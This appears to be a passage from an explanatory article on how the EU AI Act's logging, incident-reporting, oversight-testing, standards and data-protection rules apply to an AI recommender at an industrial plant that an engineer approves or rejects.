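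Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor its operation. It prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. It doesn't explicitly require the reactor's log to include the engineer's choice, so a provider could log every recommendation, omit every rejection, and argue that it had complied. The better reading is that rejections should be logged because they are relevant to identifying risks. A run of well-founded rejections may be the first sign that the model is failing.

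Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Suppose a plant calibrates its thermometers every January, and one starts to drift in February. If the plant keeps logs for only six months, then by the time it discovers the fault the following January, it has lost the records of decisions from February to early July. A plant should keep its logs for at least one calibration interval plus the time an investigation would take. Lawsuits can come much later, since the new Product Liability Directive generally lets injured people sue for up to ten years after the product reached the market. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce.

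Storage is hardly an obstacle for a system that makes 144 recommendations a day. The vial line, which these articles probably don't cover, takes 144,000 photographs in an eight-hour shift, or 144 gigabytes at one megabyte each. Its manufacturer could keep only the pictures of all rejected and undecided vials and a random sample of the rest.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the recommender runs on the supplier's servers, the plant may have only its own shift notes, so the contract should give the plant a copy of the logs.

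Nobody was hurt in the sample record, so there is no serious incident to report. The Act uses that term only for events such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The plant may still have to act under Article 26(5). If, according to the instructions, the system should have detected a drifting thermometer and it didn't, the plant has good reason to think the system presents a risk. It must then suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the instructions made the plant responsible for checking the thermometer, replacing it may be enough.

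If the reactor seriously injures someone, the plant must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. If the plant can't reach the provider, it must report in the provider's place.

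Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of an incident's causes. Even a well-meant overnight update could do this, so the plant and the provider should agree in advance who freezes the model version and copies the logs.

The maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 million would risk up to €600,000. Article 99 also sets a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A company that altered a decision log after an accident and then supplied it on request would therefore commit a separate offence.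 Article 99 sets no EU-wide maximum for breaches of Articles 72 and 73, so national law must set those penalties. However, a provider with no procedures for monitoring or incident reports would also breach Article 17, which carries the 3% maximum.

### What the Spanish guide advises

AESIA, the Spanish supervisor that usually recommends approval before action, gives the most concrete official advice on oversight records. Its non-binding guide, which predates the Omnibus, advises that the system record both the action the AI proposed or carried out and the action the person finally took, each time. This fills the gap in Article 12. The guide also recommends assessing people after their training, paying special attention to new versions of the data or the model, and having a continuity plan for when someone switches the system off.

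The guide lists 32 documents that can help show compliance. Twenty come from the provider, 11 from the deployer, and one from both. The first 24 concern how the system supports the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk, data and accuracy. Only the last eight cover how oversight itself is organised. In some of these, the plant would record how much autonomy it gives the system and the related procedure, and the provider would describe how to interrupt the system.

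AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong outputs to test whether people notice them. The list of 32 documents includes the provider's manual for this mode but no record of the test results, so a company could complete every document without showing that its reviewers had ever caught an error.

AESIA would also allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live operation they could lead to a real error. This conflicts with the airports' practice of seeding faults into everyday work. AESIA's concern is justified if the engineer's answer is the only protection against a seeded setting taking effect, but much weaker if a separate controller blocks every seeded setting. A plant that wants to seed faults in live operation should have the provider build the function and describe it in the instructions for use. If the plant builds its own version, it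 could breach its duty to follow those instructions.

### How industrial practices serve the Act

Most plants already have approval steps, alarm procedures and training files. For each practice, the table lists the provisions of the Act it helps meet, the evidence that would show it works, and what a company still lacks if it has only the paperwork its sector normally requires.

| Practice | AI Act provision | Evidence that shows it | Gap with sector paperwork alone |
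|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | 14(4)(d); 26(2) | Decision records like the sample; a test showing that nothing happens without an answer | A signature and a time, but not what the AI recommended or what the screen showed |
| Alarm response | 14(4)(a); 26(5) | Alarm log; comparison of response time with time to harm; unannounced drills | Covers process alarms, not plausible wrong recommendations that trigger no alarm; no route for warning the AI provider |
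| Second-person check | 14(3); compulsory only under 14(5) | Two judgements, recorded separately and based on different instruments | Two signatures that may rest on the same faulty reading |
| Stop function | 14(4)(e) | Test report that starts from a realistic fault and records the valve positions and the safe state reached | Proves the emergency shutdown, but not that staff can disconnect the AI and keep the batch running |
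| Operator training | 26(2); 14(4)(a)–(c); 4 | Scores on sound and wrong recommendations, for the current model version; written authority to refuse | Attendance certificates and process training that may predate the AI |
| Seeded-fault test | 14(1); 14(4)(b); supports 26(5) and 72 | Errors caught and sound outputs refused, by type of fault, person and model version | Usually no such test of the person; on a vial line, a test of the machine only |

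Much of the gap in the first five rows exists because the forms predate the AI system. They record what a person or a valve did, but not what the software recommended beforehand. Adding the output and the model version to an existing shift log would close much of that gap with little effort. The last row requires new work, and without it the other five can show only that the arrangement exists. For medicines, draft Annex 22 would partly close this gap by requiring records of human review and monitoring of the reviewer's performance.

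The provider and the plant also need to share evidence. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for effective oversight, but only the plant can see whether its engineers catch errors on the night shift. The provider needs those results for its monitoring under Article 72, and the plant needs to know if engineers at other plants are missing the same kind of fault. A contract could require both sides to exchange seeded-fault results every quarter, with the engineers' names removed.

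A complete AI Act file doesn't replace the sector's own records. The Qualified Person must still certify each batch in the register, and technicians must test the emergency shutdown on schedule. However, for products under Section A of Annex I, Article 11 allows the provider to combine the technical documentation for the AI Act and the sector's own law into a single set.

### Which standards count so far

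Only one of the three standards that matter most for these records has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, the step that creates a presumption of compliance:

| Standard | Subject | Stage | Cited in the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 | Yes, in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026 | No |

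CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the two European standards bodies responsible, calls EN 18286 the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of new regulation, records that Implementing Decision 2026/2274 cited the standard with effect from 14 October. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists it as "Not Harmonized", but catalogues can lag behind, so a company should check the Official Journal itself.

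The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission reviews each finished standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law. Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to comply, and an authority that doubts this has to show what is wrong. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 is about the provider's organisation. Its October 2025 draft had clauses on documentation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and it defined quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. Following EN 18286 shows that a supplier has orderly procedures, but it is little evidence that anyone can oversee the supplier's reactor system.

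The draft logging standard went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Its table of contents lists clauses on choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, protecting logs and privacy, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. The only heading about people who review outputs is in the part on remote biometric identification, as in Article 12. Unless the text covers the engineer's decision elsewhere, a provider could follow the standard and still supply a log that doesn't record it.

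CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. One supplier could accept an accident every 10,000 years and another could accept one every 1,000, and both could follow the standard. This is defensible in a document that covers every sector, but it means the plant has to ask its supplier which level it chose.

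On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters to plants because the standards will largely determine what counts as an adequate log.

### Whether a record can prove judgement

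A fair objection is that even the sample record proves only that an engineer clicked "reject" after 2 minutes and 42 seconds. The engineer may have spent most of that time on something else. Cristina Chiorsac, in the same thread, considers recording an approval much easier than showing that a person had the context, understanding, authority and opportunity to judge.

Shiraki would address this with fuller records. For each decision, the person would record the question, what they were trying to protect, what they were allowed to do, and why they decided as they did. This would help after a serious event, but it isn't practical as a routine. If it took two minutes per recommendation, an engineer with 48 recommendations in a shift would spend 96 minutes writing, and by the second week many of the entries would be copies of earlier ones. A plant could reserve the fuller records for rejections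 and changes above a certain size.

Records can more easily show that an engineer failed to exercise judgement than that they exercised it. If an engineer accepts 40 recommendations in under two seconds each, the log shows that they didn't check them. Longer times are ambiguous. Suppose one engineer takes 15 seconds per decision and catches 27 of 30 seeded faults, while another takes 90 seconds and catches 12. The second looks more conscientious in the log, but the seeded faults show that the first checks more effectively.

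A test shows whether an engineer usually notices errors when using a particular version of the AI system and a particular screen, while the decision log shows whether conditions on the day of the accident were like those of the test. If the engineer normally has two minutes to decide but had ten seconds that afternoon, a good test score is weak evidence about that decision. A stored copy of the screen also lets investigators test other engineers on the same case.

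Another contributor, Remy Wehrung, expects companies to use AI agents to record the context of decisions and check whether the conditions for oversight were met. Software can record what was on the screen more reliably than a tired engineer can describe it. Letting an AI agent decide whether the engineer's judgement was good enough is riskier, because someone would then have to test the agent too.

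### Recording decisions without policing engineers

The useful fields in the sample record also track one employee's work in detail, including how fast engineer 14 decides, how often they disagree with the machine and which faults they miss. If managers use these figures for bonuses or discipline, engineers will change how they work. They may wait a minute before clicking "accept", or avoid a justified halt because it will be recorded under their code.

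Data protection law applies as soon as the plant can link a code to a person. Under the GDPR, the plant needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, and may not collect more data than that purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The AI Act requires the plant to keep logs for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

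The AI Act can also apply to the monitoring itself. Annex III lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the plant buys an AI tool that scores its engineers on their acceptance patterns, that tool could be a high-risk system from 2 December 2027 and would then need its own logs and overseer. Wehrung's compliance agents could easily fall into this category. A spreadsheet that counts missed faults by a fixed formula would not, because it isn't an AI system. Since February 2025, the Act has banned workplace use of software that infers engineers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

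A plant can reduce the conflict by logging each decision under a code instead of the engineer's name. Someone outside the production department would hold the key. Managers would see results for the whole team, and only the engineer and the trainer would see individual seeded-fault scores. Investigators would get the name after an accident. The plant could delete the link between code and name after a year or so, unless an investigation is open, and keep the technical data for longer.

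Even then, in a team of four engineers, anyone with the shift schedule can work out who engineer 14 is. Before it switches the logging on, the plant should therefore agree in writing with the workers' representatives on what it may use the records for.
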